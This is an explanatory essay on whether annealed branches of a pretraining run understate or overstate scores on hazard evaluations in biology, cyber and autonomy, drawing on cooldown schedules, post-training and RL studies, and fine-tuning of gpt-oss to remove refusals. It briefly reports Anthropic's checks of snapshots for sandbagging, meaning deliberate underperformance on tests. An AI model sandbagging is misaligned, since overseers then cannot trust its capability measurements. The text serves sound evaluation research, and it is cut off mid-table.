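# Whether annealed branches of a training run understate or overstate dangerous capabilities

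## What an annealed branch is and what its score is meant to predict

Training a large language model begins with pretraining, a long stage in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text. During this stage, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Many developers then train the model on selected data in a planned late stage called mid-training. The final stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent, mainly through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which is training on example answers, and reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward that scores each attempt.

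Developers of the most capable models also run hazard evaluations, which test whether a model could help cause severe harm, mainly in biology or cybersecurity, or through autonomous action. They usually run these tests when a release is approaching. A developer who wants an earlier warning has to test a model in the middle of pretraining, when it scores poorly partly because its learning rate is still high, regardless of what it has learned. To address this, the developer creates an annealed branch by copying a checkpoint and lowering the copy's learning rate to zero over a short side run. The developer then tests the branch while the main run continues.

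It is an open question whether the score of such a branch understates or overstates dangerous capability. No published study appears to have measured the error directly on hazard evaluations. The evidence comes from mathematics, coding and general-knowledge benchmarks, much of it on small models, so any conclusion about biology or cyber is an inference.

### The learning rate and the cooldown

Each training step changes the model's weights slightly, and the learning rate sets the size of the change. For years most developers used a cosine schedule, in which the learning rate peaks early and then declines along a cosine curve until the planned end of the run. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (Hägele, Bakouch and colleagues, 2024) explains that a cosine run reaches its best loss (the model's error in predicting text) only at the length for which the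 developer planned it. A checkpoint from halfway through has a worse loss than a complete run of half the length, so testing it underestimates what that much training can do.

The same thing happens on benchmarks. *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints at 20 billion and 40 billion tokens, both from a run to 160 billion, with models that had completed full runs of 20 billion and 40 billion. The checkpoints lagged on general tasks. They also lagged on easy problems from a mathematics benchmark, and there the models had already been through a round of SFT on 100,000 examples, so a little fine-tuning did not make up for the missing end of the schedule. (The complete runs had also repeated some of their data, which may account for part of the gap.)

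The warmup-stable-decay schedule gets around the problem. The rate climbs briefly to a peak during the warmup, stays there for the long stable phase, and falls towards zero in a final cooldown. Hägele and colleagues found that one shape for the fall beat a straight line consistently. If $n$ is the current step, $N$ the last step and $N_{\text{decay}}$ the number of cooldown steps, the peak rate is multiplied by

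$$f(n) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{n-(N-N_{\text{decay}})}{N_{\text{decay}}}}$$

so that the rate halves within the first quarter of the cooldown and takes the remaining three quarters to reach zero. Since the stable phase has no built-in end, a developer can start a cooldown from any checkpoint in it. The main run continues from the same checkpoint at the high rate, undisturbed.

*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes annealed branches from the production run of an 8-billion-parameter Japanese model. The team forked the stable run and decayed the learning rate only in the forks, which ended at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens. In each branch, benchmark scores rose quickly once the decay began. The same happened in a later phase of pretraining, most strongly on grade-school mathematics problems and on reasoning tasks that the model answers step by step.

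When Hägele and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, scores on some benchmarks rose at the start of the cooldown while others did not, and the researchers could not explain the difference. One therefore cannot assume that scores on a given hazard evaluation will rise.

### What the cooldown changes in the model

The usual explanation comes from *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen et al., 2024), which compares the loss landscape to a river valley, with height representing loss. The valley has steep walls and a floor that slopes gently downstream. At a high learning rate, the steps are too large for the weights to settle on the floor, so they bounce between the walls as they drift downstream. The bouncing raises the loss only until the steps get small, but the progress downstream lasts.

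Wen and colleagues calculate the size of the bouncing for plain stochastic gradient descent, the simplest training method. Let $\eta$ be the learning rate, $\sigma^2$ the variance of the noise in each step, and $d$ the number of directions in which the weights bounce. They prove that the squared distance from the valley floor, weighted by the steepness of the walls, averages close to $d\eta\sigma^2/2$. The extra loss is half of that. Because it is proportional to $\eta$, it is largest for a checkpoint at the peak learning rate and disappears for a branch whose rate has reached zero. Real runs use a more complicated optimizer, AdamW, so the formula is better treated as a guide to how the extra loss varies than to its size.

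The shape appears in experiments. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, cooled one 210-million-parameter model using many learning-rate curves and found that its perplexity (the loss on another scale) followed the shape of each. They also plotted the loss along the line from the checkpoint to the finished branch and along the direction of ten ordinary training steps. At the start of the cooldown, a valley runs along the line to the finished branch. The valley is fainter halfway through, and by the end only a basin remains.

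The cooldown moves the model to a lower loss within one connected basin. Hägele and colleagues tested this by mixing the weights from before and after the cooldown in varying proportions, which traces a straight line between them. The loss fell smoothly along the line from the earlier weights to the later ones. If the two were in separate basins, we would expect it to rise somewhere along the way.

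Checkpoint merging provides a different kind of evidence because it involves no further training. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes averaging the weights of recent stable-phase checkpoints of a 120-billion-parameter model, in proportions chosen to imitate a cooldown. The merged model scored 2 to 4 points higher than the latest single checkpoint across 12 benchmarks, a gain that must have come from capability already present in the checkpoints' weights.

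A cooldown on unchanged data probably mostly reveals what the checkpoint already knows.

A cooldown also trains the model on more tokens. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging weights narrowed the gap to a real cooldown in their 210-million-parameter model but didn't close it. NVIDIA switched to higher-quality data when its final cooldown began, so nobody can separate the effect of the data from that of the cooldown in that run. Dremov and colleagues looked for what changes inside the model during a cooldown but reached no useful conclusion.

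### How long a cooldown takes, and what it costs

In published experiments, the cooldown usually takes up about 20% of the run. Hägele and colleagues found that the benefit levels off at around 20% for a 124-million-parameter model, though on a longer run a cooldown of 5% nearly matched a full cosine schedule. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) sets the cooldown at about 20% of the stable-phase steps. NVIDIA used 5 trillion of its 25 trillion tokens for the final decay.

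Side branches can be much shorter. Liu and colleagues trained each of theirs for 100,000 steps, or roughly 210 billion tokens. That is 10% of the training that preceded the earliest branch and about 3% of the training that preceded the last. In *WSM*, Tian and colleagues (2025) cooled a checkpoint at 7 trillion tokens over only 100 billion tokens of high-quality data, less than 2% of its prior training.

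Keeping the cooldown short saves compute. NVIDIA estimates that four dedicated decay runs, two of 1.5 trillion tokens and two of half a trillion, would have taken about 16% of its pretraining compute. But a short cooldown may leave some ability hidden. In trial runs by Liu and colleagues, performance kept improving with longer decays over the whole range they tried. The result also depends partly on chance. When Dremov and colleagues cooled the same checkpoint repeatedly with the data in different orders, the resulting models differed. They measured this difference only in loss, so it is unclear how many benchmark points it corresponds to.

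### Three things a branch score might estimate

Suppose a branch scores 42 out of 100 on a hazard evaluation. Whether 42 is too low or too high depends on the target, which is the quantity the developer wants the score to estimate. There are three possible targets.

The checkpoint's present ability is what the model has already learned at that point in the run, which matters to a developer worried about theft of the weights this week. The finished model's ability is what the same test will measure after the rest of pretraining, mid-training and post-training, and it matters for planning safeguards before release. The most a skilled misuser could draw out is higher still, since such a person may fine-tune the weights, build better tools around the model, or let it try a task many times.

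The signed error is the branch score minus the target score, so a negative error means the branch understates the target score. In the following example, the numbers are invented, and the developer has annealed the branch on data richer in science and code than ordinary pretraining text.

| Target | Target score (invented) | Signed error of a branch at 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint's present ability | 38 | +4 |
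| Finished model's ability | 60 | −18 |
| Most a skilled misuser could draw out | 68 | −26 |

The branch's score overstates the checkpoint's by 4 points, because the branch learned something from the richer data that the checkpoint had not, and understates the finished model's by 18. People who disagree about whether branches understate or overstate capabilities may simply be using different rows of this table.

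### The bookkeeping

For the finished model, one can split the error into parts:

finished score = branch score + learning in the rest of the run + post-training gain − the part owed to anneal data that the finished model will lack − the part owed to elicitation that does not carry over

Anneal data is the data used during the cooldown. Elicitation covers the prompts, tools, scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a task in many steps) and any light training that testers use to make a model show what it can do. Testers may tune these to the quirks of one branch, in which case some of the benefit does not carry over to other models.

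With invented numbers again, the sum is 42 + 5 + 20 − 4 − 3 = 60. The signed error follows by rearranging:

signed error = (anneal-data part + elicitation part) − (later learning + post-training gain) = (4 + 3) − (5 + 20) = −18

A branch therefore overstates the finished model's score only if the two parts that inflate the branch's score add up to more than the model has yet to gain. This is very unlikely if post-training adds 20 points. If it adds only 1 point and the other figures stay the same, the branch overstates the score by 1 point. Much of the dispute depends on how much post-training raises scores on a particular hazard test.

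How much learning remains depends on where the developer cuts the branch. Liu and colleagues' first branch ended at 2.1 trillion tokens, when the plan still included more than 8 trillion tokens of pretraining, some of it in a phase with extra mathematics and code. Mid-training on 1.2 trillion tokens would follow, and then post-training. A branch cut at the end of pretraining would have had only mid-training and post-training ahead of it.

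The terms of the sum are not independent. Suppose the developer adds question-and-answer examples to the anneal data, and the branch score rises from 42 to 48. The finished model will still score 60, because it comes from the main run and post-training teaches it the same habits as those examples: following instructions and answering in the expected form. The branch's extra 6 points are therefore part of the post-training gain. Only 14 points of that gain remain, and the sum becomes 48 + 5 + 14 − 4 − 3 = 60. A developer who reuses the figure of 20 from an earlier model counts the 6 points twice and forecasts 66.

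Something similar applies to the anneal-data term. If the main run will later use the same science and code in its own mid-training, the finished model will have learned from them too, so the 4 points should count as later learning that the branch received early. The cooldown may also change how much a model gains from further training. Points are also an awkward unit near the top of a scale, because a model that scores 85 out of 100 cannot gain 20.

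### Who tests models before they are finished

Developers who anneal or merge checkpoints mid-run are mostly checking whether the run is going well or comparing data mixtures, not testing for hazards. The case for running hazard evaluations early is that safeguards take time to build and weights need protection as soon as they exist.

The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers who sign up to run "lighter-touch model evaluations" throughout a model's life, at trigger points that they define by time, training compute, stage of development or similar measures. These evaluations can be automated and don't have to meet the Code's full standards. A worrying result can lead to a broader assessment, and developers must in any case complete a full one before the model goes on the market. If a branch understates dangerous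 capabilities, developers may therefore miss the need for a closer look. Measure 1.2, which sets out these evaluations, lets developers decide how to prepare a checkpoint for them.

Signing the Code is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer who follows it complies with the underlying law, according to the Georgetown research center CSET (2025). The safety duties cover models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Commission will begin enforcement on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

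The evaluation group METR gives an example of trigger points in its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which is written for a hypothetical developer and is not METR's own recommendation. The developer tests at each doubling of effective compute and after each phase of post-training, among other occasions. If efficiency stays constant over a run, nearly half of pretraining can still remain after the last doubling, and all of that would count as later learning in the sum above.

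Anthropic has reported tests of unfinished models for some time, but these are not tests of annealed branches. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes evaluations on multiple "snapshots" from throughout the training process. It lists several "helpful, honest, and harmless" snapshots, which had been through broad safety training, several "helpful-only" snapshots without the safeguards, and the final release candidate. All of these come from post-training. A pretraining checkpoint, annealed or not, has not yet been trained into a helpful assistant of either kind.

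The same card is less clear about when two other snapshots were taken. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes its passage on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms on a test. To check for this, Anthropic sampled transcripts from "two partially-trained snapshots", among other versions. That phrase could describe any stage of training, but the snapshots seem more likely to come from post-training, because the check also looked for refusals, which models mostly learn at that stage.

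The practice was much the same by September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes weighing the trend across snapshots together with the capabilities of the release candidate. For some biology tests, Anthropic relied on an earlier helpful-only snapshot because refusals were lowering the scores.

The error in such snapshots' scores differs from the error in a branch's score. The snapshots come after pretraining, so their scores already include all of its gains and some or most of the gains from post-training. They also show that capabilities need not improve evenly during a run. With Opus 4.6, Anthropic found some snapshots stronger on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests and others stronger on cyber or autonomy tests, and it counted the best score from any of them. That rule is cautious,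 though the best of several noisy scores tends to be a little high. The trend across the snapshots describes only the last stretch of training, so a developer cannot use it to work out how large the error would have been for a branch from the middle of pretraining.

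## The view that branches understate because post-training is missing

An annealed branch comes straight out of pretraining, with no SFT, no RL, and no practice with tools such as a terminal or a web browser. The finished model will have had all three. People who think branches understate dangerous capabilities conclude that a branch's score is a lower bound, and that the finished model will probably score much higher.

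The format of the test already puts a branch without post-training at a disadvantage. Pretraining checkpoints follow instructions so unreliably that Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, put eight worked examples before every question when testing theirs. Worked examples probably help less on an agentic evaluation, where the model has to write tool calls in an exact syntax, read the results, and follow a plan for dozens of steps. A branch that gets the syntax wrong scores zero, even if it has learned a lot about the software it is attacking.

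Evaluators make the same argument about any weakly elicited model. METR's elicitation guidelines (2024) aim for a score that reflects what a model could do "with plausible amounts of post-training enhancement", partly because someone may later fine-tune or otherwise modify it. In a companion report, METR (2024) suggests adding a safety margin to evaluation results, since the developer may improve its post-training before the next round of tests and outsiders may do the same with stolen weights. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, describes good elicitation as a way to avoid underestimating models. It has also warned that estimates of cyber risk depend on the test's computing budget, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have already drawn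 hidden capabilities out of models long after release.

None of these sources discusses annealed branches, but the reasoning carries over. Let $S(w, e)$ be the score of a model with weights $w$ under elicitation $e$, and let $E$ be the set of everything that a skilled misuser could try, including fine-tuning. The most that the misuser could draw out is

$$\max_{e \in E} S(w, e)$$

and a test with any single $e$ from that set can't score higher, apart from noise. A branch that answers a plain prompt is one such test. So if the misuser has the branch's weights, the lower bound is true almost by definition.

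A branch's score is not a guaranteed lower bound on the finished model's score, because a developer chooses one post-training recipe with usefulness and safety in mind, and that recipe may not raise every score. Even where the bound holds, somebody has to estimate how far the true capability exceeds it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) makes this point about security, arguing that a developer must guard against at least the capabilities a test has demonstrated but cannot tell from the test how much further to go. In *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, Redwood Research describes a way to get a firmer bound, in which the developer replaces the feared user with a stand-in who is at least as dangerous and measures what the stand-in achieves. A tester who only prompts a branch is a poor stand-in for a user who can train it.

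### How much a small dose of fine-tuning adds

*No Second Run* (2026), a report by the Shanghai Innovation Institute and Xinxu AI, gives detailed measurements of the gap during the pretraining of a model called 801-30B-A3B. The model has 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active for any one token, and trained on 11.8 trillion tokens. The team fine-tuned each of 23 checkpoints from the run on the same 6.33 billion tokens of mathematics, science, code and instruction-following examples, with no RL. The 13 earlier checkpoints trained on this data twice and the 10 later ones once, so only scores within each group are comparable.

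Between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the checkpoints' base scores (their average on 22 benchmarks before any fine-tuning) stayed near 61. After SFT, their average on a different set of 13 benchmarks rose from 65.34 to 66.83. The pattern repeated between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens, when base scores stayed near 65 and post-SFT scores rose from 70.54 to 72.93. A developer who watched only the base scores would have thought the model had stopped improving.

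These gains are small, and the team fine-tuned each checkpoint only once, so a half-point difference between neighboring checkpoints could easily be chance. But the scores climb fairly steadily over six checkpoints in the first interval and eight in the second, so the overall trend is unlikely to be noise. The base and post-SFT scores come from different sets of benchmarks, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the size of the gap.

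Base scores were also a poor guide to which checkpoint would be best after SFT. The team calculated rank correlations between the base and post-SFT scores, where 1 means the two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.796 for the earlier group of checkpoints and 0.438 for the later one. The 0.796 overstates the agreement, because the earlier group includes checkpoints from early in the run that did badly on both measures. For the six checkpoints between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, the published scores give a correlation of about −0.55. The checkpoint with the highest base score came third after SFT, and the one with the lowest came first. Six checkpoints are too few to establish a negative relationship, but they show no sign of agreement either.

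None of the 23 checkpoints had gone through a cooldown. They all come from the first 11.5 trillion tokens, when the team held the learning rate at $5 \times 10^{-4}$ after a brief warmup. This leaves two explanations for the flat base scores. The team's explanation is that the model kept gaining abilities that show only after some post-training. Alternatively, the high learning rate may have obscured the model's progress, and fine-tuning, which usually ends at a low learning rate, may have let the weights settle as a cooldown would have.

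The first explanation seems more important. In the river-valley picture, bouncing between the walls should set every checkpoint back by roughly the same amount, which would lower the curve without flattening it. Still, bouncing adds scatter, and benchmark scores do not follow the loss evenly, so annealed branches cut at 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens might have differed more than the raw checkpoints did. The experiment shows that base scores from uncooled checkpoints can fail to reflect progress, but it is an inference that scores from annealed branches fail in the same way.

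The final base model is closer to an annealed branch, because the team lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak over the last 200 billion tokens of pretraining. The team then tested this model and several rivals before and after the same SFT, and four benchmarks appear in both rounds. The table compares 801-30B with Alibaba's Qwen3-30B, which has the same architecture.

| Benchmark | 801-30B, base | 801-30B, after SFT | Qwen3-30B, base | Qwen3-30B, after SFT |
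|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 68.4 | 80.0 | 45.2 | 77.4 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 92.8 | 95.8 | 82.8 | 95.6 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 73.2 | 98.4 | 76.6 | 96.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 78.8 | 95.1 | 72.0 | 91.4 |

801-30B's gains after post-training range from 3 points on grade-school mathematics, where it had little room to improve, to 25 points on competition mathematics. On MMLU-Pro, it gained 12 points and Qwen3-30B gained 32, and their final scores were within 3 points of each other. Some of these gains come from changes in the test conditions, such as a much higher limit on answer length for the programming problems. But a higher limit mainly helps models that have learned to reason at length, which post-training teaches them to do.

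The gap also depends on how much fine-tuning the testers do. The team found that scores on a given task rise roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of SFT steps $N$:

$$s(N) = b + k \log_{10} \frac{N}{N_0}$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of steps at the first test, $b$ is the fitted score at that point, and $k$ is the gain for every tenfold increase in steps. On SWE-bench Pro, where an agent has to fix problems in real software projects, 801-30B scored 26.95 after 30 steps of fine-tuning and 43.37 after 1,922. Qwen3-30B scored zero after both 30 and 120 steps, and 8.76 after 1,922. 801-30B's pretraining data included transcripts of agents at work, which may explain its head start. Anyone who tested Qwen3-30B after 120 steps would have recorded no ability, and an annealed branch usually gets no such fine-tuning.

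On BFCL, a function-calling benchmark, 801-30B started about 9 points behind Qwen3-30B and finished 2 points ahead. Its score rose by 8.62 points per tenfold increase in steps, compared with 3.33 for Qwen3-30B. A developer who compares two branches after only a little fine-tuning may therefore misjudge which is more dangerous.

### Reinforcement learning on very early checkpoints

The second experiment replaces SFT with RL and starts much earlier in pretraining. Bansal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics. They then applied RL directly to intermediate checkpoints, using problems modeled on GSM8K. They rewarded correct final answers and added a small reward for correct formatting. The checkpoint at 4 billion tokens solved about 2% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt before RL and about 18% after it.

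That is a ninefold gain from a checkpoint only 8% of the way through its training data. The model learned only from its own attempts, without any worked solutions. From the 10-billion-token checkpoint on, RL alone did about as well as the standard SFT followed by RL.

This checkpoint was also uncooled. The run used a cosine schedule, so at 4 billion tokens the learning rate was still about 99% of its peak. The RL stage used a rate 400 times lower than that peak, so it may have had a little of the effect of a cooldown. This seems unlikely to explain most of the gain, but there is no comparison with RL on a cooled copy of the same checkpoint, which would settle the question.

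On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, RL alone still raised scores, but throughout pretraining they stayed below those from SFT followed by RL. A model with 4 billion parameters started from higher scores but gained no more from RL than the smaller one. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics-heavy data to pretraining made the gains from RL substantially larger. If the same holds for hazardous domains, how much a branch understates capabilities depends on how much relevant material the model has already been trained on.

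RL also failed on some random seeds (the starting values for the random choices in training) when applied to early checkpoints, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, and the 18% comes from a run that worked. In one failed run, the reward during training looked nearly identical to that of a successful run, but on fresh problems the model earned little beyond the reward for formatting. For the misuser target, counting the successful run is fair because a misuser can keep trying. But a developer who applies RL to a branch once and sees no improvement has learned very little about the branch's limits.

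The researchers did find that checkpoints that solved more test problems when allowed several attempts generally scored higher after RL. A developer could therefore get some idea of how well a branch would do after RL by sampling from it repeatedly, without spending the compute to run RL.

### What further training added to a finished model

Neither experiment tested for dangerous capabilities. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, though their model had already been through post-training. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, the team fine-tuned a near-final version, mostly with additional RL, to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars.

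In biology, the team gave the model a web browser and ran RL on a mix of biology tasks and training to stop it refusing. Scores rose substantially on many of the benchmarks, most dramatically on a set of long-form questions about creating biological threats. The released model scores zero on those questions because it refuses to answer, while the fine-tuned model passed the expert baseline of about 20%. The fine-tuned model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols, even though the team had built training data for that skill.

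In cybersecurity, the team trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, then tested it on held-out professional-level ones. In these challenges, the solver breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden string. Scores rose slightly but stayed within the original model's confidence intervals. On simulated networks, where an attack takes a chain of steps, every model scored zero without hints. Supervised fine-tuning and two ways of choosing among repeated attempts added no more than four percentage points.

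Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gains to the removal of refusals and to browsing. Neither helped in cybersecurity. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, and the fine-tuned one didn't try to browse in 74% of cases. Its failures mostly came from general weaknesses as an agent, such as managing time badly or giving up on promising approaches, and gpt-oss had already received extensive agentic training.

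For an annealed branch, this pattern could well reverse. A branch has had no safety training, so it has few refusals to remove, and the part of the biology gain that came from removing them mostly disappears. It has also had none of the general agent training that gpt-oss had already received, so that training would still raise its cyber scores. The small cyber effect in this study is therefore weak evidence that a branch's cyber scores are accurate, because it shows only that a model with plenty of agent training gains little from a bit more.

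The study may also underestimate what a determined group could do. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their scaffolding simple, and that more pretraining on biology might have taught the model things that RL cannot. METR reviewed the method before the release, under a nondisclosure agreement. Its recommendations had to be feasible within 14 business days, and it did not assess the model's overall capabilities or whether OpenAI should release the weights.

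METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. By its count, OpenAI carried out five of the six. One was to separate failures due to refusal from failures due to inability, and nobody could have explained the biology result without doing so. Another led to the training data on faulty protocols. The sixth was to provide clear criteria for when a model counts as "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI's framework treats a model as a serious risk. OpenAI replied that it has internal thresholds for biology but did not share them, so outsiders can see how far the scores moved but not how close they came to the "High" threshold.

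### Whether RL adds ability or only reliability

Suppose RL raises a model's score from 20% to 60%. The model may have learned to solve problems that used to be beyond it, or it may now solve reliably what it used to solve occasionally. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. They draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ that are correct, and calculate

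$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

where the fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ are all wrong. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1%, but a pass@256 of 92%. If RL improves pass@1 and leaves pass@256 where it was, it has probably added only reliability.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found roughly this in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. Models with RL did better on the first attempt, but their base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a science and mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version at 128 attempts. To check whether the base model was guessing, the researchers read its reasoning on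 the hardest grade-school problems it had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why ordinary RL would behave like this. In GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, the model attempts each problem several times, and each attempt gets an "advantage" that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

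$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for a wrong one, $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation over the group, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Ordinary RL therefore provides little training signal on problems the model can't solve.

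In experiments by Cai and colleagues on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, ordinary RL lowered pass@256 by an average of 0.5 percentage points. But when they first fine-tuned the models on a stronger model's solutions to problems near the limit of the models' ability, and then ran RL, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the base models. They used only 20 such problems per round, over three rounds. Developers commonly combine fine-tuning on good solutions with RL, so a finished model can solve problems that its base model would not have solved in hundreds of attempts.

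Others find that RL alone can expand the range of problems a model can solve. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, RL applied directly to early checkpoints raised both pass@1 and pass@32, and pass@32 fell only when RL followed SFT. They suggest that SFT narrows the model. That explanation doesn't fit the mathematics results of Yue and colleagues, who also studied RL applied directly to base models, unless those models had already seen something like SFT data late in pretraining. Also, 32 attempts may be too few to show the base model catching up with the RL-trained one.

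Tool use may be different again. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter model a search tool and questions that need two searches, the second depending on the result of the first. With 64 attempts per question, the original model solved 77 out of 100 questions. After RL it solved 81, and after SFT on the same training questions it solved 73. The RL model solved five questions that the original hadn't and failed one that the original had solved, but chance alone would produce a split at least this lopsided about one time in five. The gap between RL and SFT is more convincing, since nine questions were solved only after RL and one only after SFT. The original model had already been through instruction tuning, so the result may not carry over to a raw branch.

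On balance, RL on short mathematics and coding problems seems to add mostly reliability, at least at the scale of these experiments. Whether the same is true for tool use is an open question. But reliability alone can greatly improve performance on a long task. If an attack takes 50 steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the attack in about 0.5% of attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds in about 60%. The less reliable model can in a sense already do every step, but it isn't much use to an attacker.

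The dispute affects how a developer might correct a branch's score. If RL adds only reliability, then the branch's pass@256 is a rough ceiling on what RL could turn into a first-attempt score, and the developer can measure it without any training. This could work for short questions with automatic grading, but it fails on long tasks. At a 70% success rate per step, the 50-step chain succeeds about once in 55 million attempts, so no realistic amount of sampling would show what the model could do after a modest improvement per step.

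### When the lower bound fails

A branch's score is a lower bound on the finished model's score only if the branch has no capabilities that the finished model will lack. Post-training can remove capabilities, so the branch's score may not be a lower bound even when the developer annealed the branch on ordinary pretraining data.

Post-training can reduce the variety of a model's answers. The results of Yue and colleagues suggest that the branch could outscore the finished model when both get 128 attempts per problem, provided that RL was the only stage in between. Hazard evaluations in cybersecurity sometimes allow repeated attempts because a real attacker could make them too.

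Fine-tuning can also erode general ability. Bansal and colleagues found that SFT on mathematics lowered their small model's average score on six benchmarks in other subjects by 4 to 8 points, while RL barely lowered it. A commercial developer fine-tunes on a much broader mixture and would probably see a smaller drop. Still, a drop of 4 to 8 points could outweigh the gain from post-training on a multiple-choice test of a specialized subject that post-training does not cover.

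Refusals are the most extreme case. The released gpt-oss scored zero on the questions about biological threats because it refused them, so a branch from the same run that attempted them would almost certainly have scored at least as high. A branch can therefore overstate what the released model will tell an ordinary user and still greatly understate what that model will do once someone removes its refusals.

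These exceptions are narrow and mostly concern knowledge questions, repeated sampling and models that refuse. On agentic tests scored on a single attempt, a branch seems to have nothing that would make up for its lack of post-training. The comparison changes if the developer anneals the branch on special data. *No Second Run* warns that a pretraining team can "borrow against" post-training by adding SFT data too early, which raises the current score but reduces later gains. A branch annealed on such data will score closer to the finished model. If the main run never sees that data, or if the data contains the test questions, the branch can score higher than the finished model.

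## The view that branches overstate because of their anneal data

The data in a cooldown can change a branch's score as much as the missing post-training does. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes two experimental anneals of 100 billion tokens each, which the Allen Institute for AI ran while choosing mid-training data for its open Olmo 3 models. One left out mathematics, code and worked reasoning in favor of web text and question-and-answer data, and the resulting model averaged 27.5 on a group of mathematics benchmarks. The other favored mathematics, code and reasoning, and its model averaged 60.8. On multiple-choice questions outside the sciences, the first model scored higher, at 78.1 compared with 69.6.

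People who think branches overstate dangerous capabilities base their view on results like these. They argue that a branch's score mostly reflects what it learned from its last few billion tokens. If those tokens are rich in science and code and the stable-phase data was not, the developer will credit the checkpoint with skills it doesn't have.

### Why the last tokens count for so much

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used this effect to judge whether a small dataset was worth including in pretraining. The team took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through its training and lowered the learning rate to zero over 40 billion tokens, drawing 30% of them from the new dataset and 70% from the usual mixture. This is an annealed branch like the ones hazard testers use to evaluate a checkpoint, except that Meta used it to evaluate the dataset. The method works only if 12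 billion new tokens can noticeably change the scores of a model already trained on trillions.

The arithmetic of the optimizer helps explain why they can. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, point out that AdamW shrinks the weights slightly at every step before adding the new update. If $\eta_j$ is the learning rate at step $j$ and $\lambda$ is a constant called the weight decay, the checkpoint's own weights survive a cooldown multiplied by

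$$\prod_j (1-\eta_j\lambda) \approx e^{-\lambda\sum_j \eta_j}$$

and the updates made during the cooldown supply the rest. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, give enough settings to work this out for a 1.9-billion-parameter model from the video company Bilibili. Its learning rate peaks at 0.0005 and falls to 1% of that, and its weight decay is 0.1. Over a 50,000-step cooldown in a straight line, the factor comes to about 0.28.

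So in this sense, nearly three quarters of the final weights date from the cooldown. The same isn't necessarily true of the model's knowledge, because many of the updates only restore what the shrinking removed. But those updates are computed on the anneal data, so whatever that data emphasizes comes out stronger.

The position of the data within the cooldown also matters. Bergsma and colleagues trained 610-million-parameter models, inserting the same 5 billion tokens of code-rich data into a different tenth of each run. The code helped most when inserted at the point in training whose batches gave the finished model its lowest loss. When the learning rate fell to zero, that point came shortly before the end, since the last few steps are too small to change the model much.

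### Four ways that anneal data raises a score

Anneal data can raise a branch's test score by teaching it a new skill, teaching it the test's format, including leaked test questions that it memorizes, or giving it examples it would otherwise have seen in post-training. Whether the higher score is an overstatement depends on what the score is meant to estimate.

| What the branch gains | Checkpoint's present ability | Finished model's ability | Most a skilled misuser could draw out |
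|---|---|---|---|
| A new skill | Overstated | Overstated only if the main run never teaches the skill | Not overstated if the misuser can get similar data |
| The format of the test | Not overstated | Not overstated | Not overstated |
| Leaked test questions | Overstated | Overstated | Overstated |
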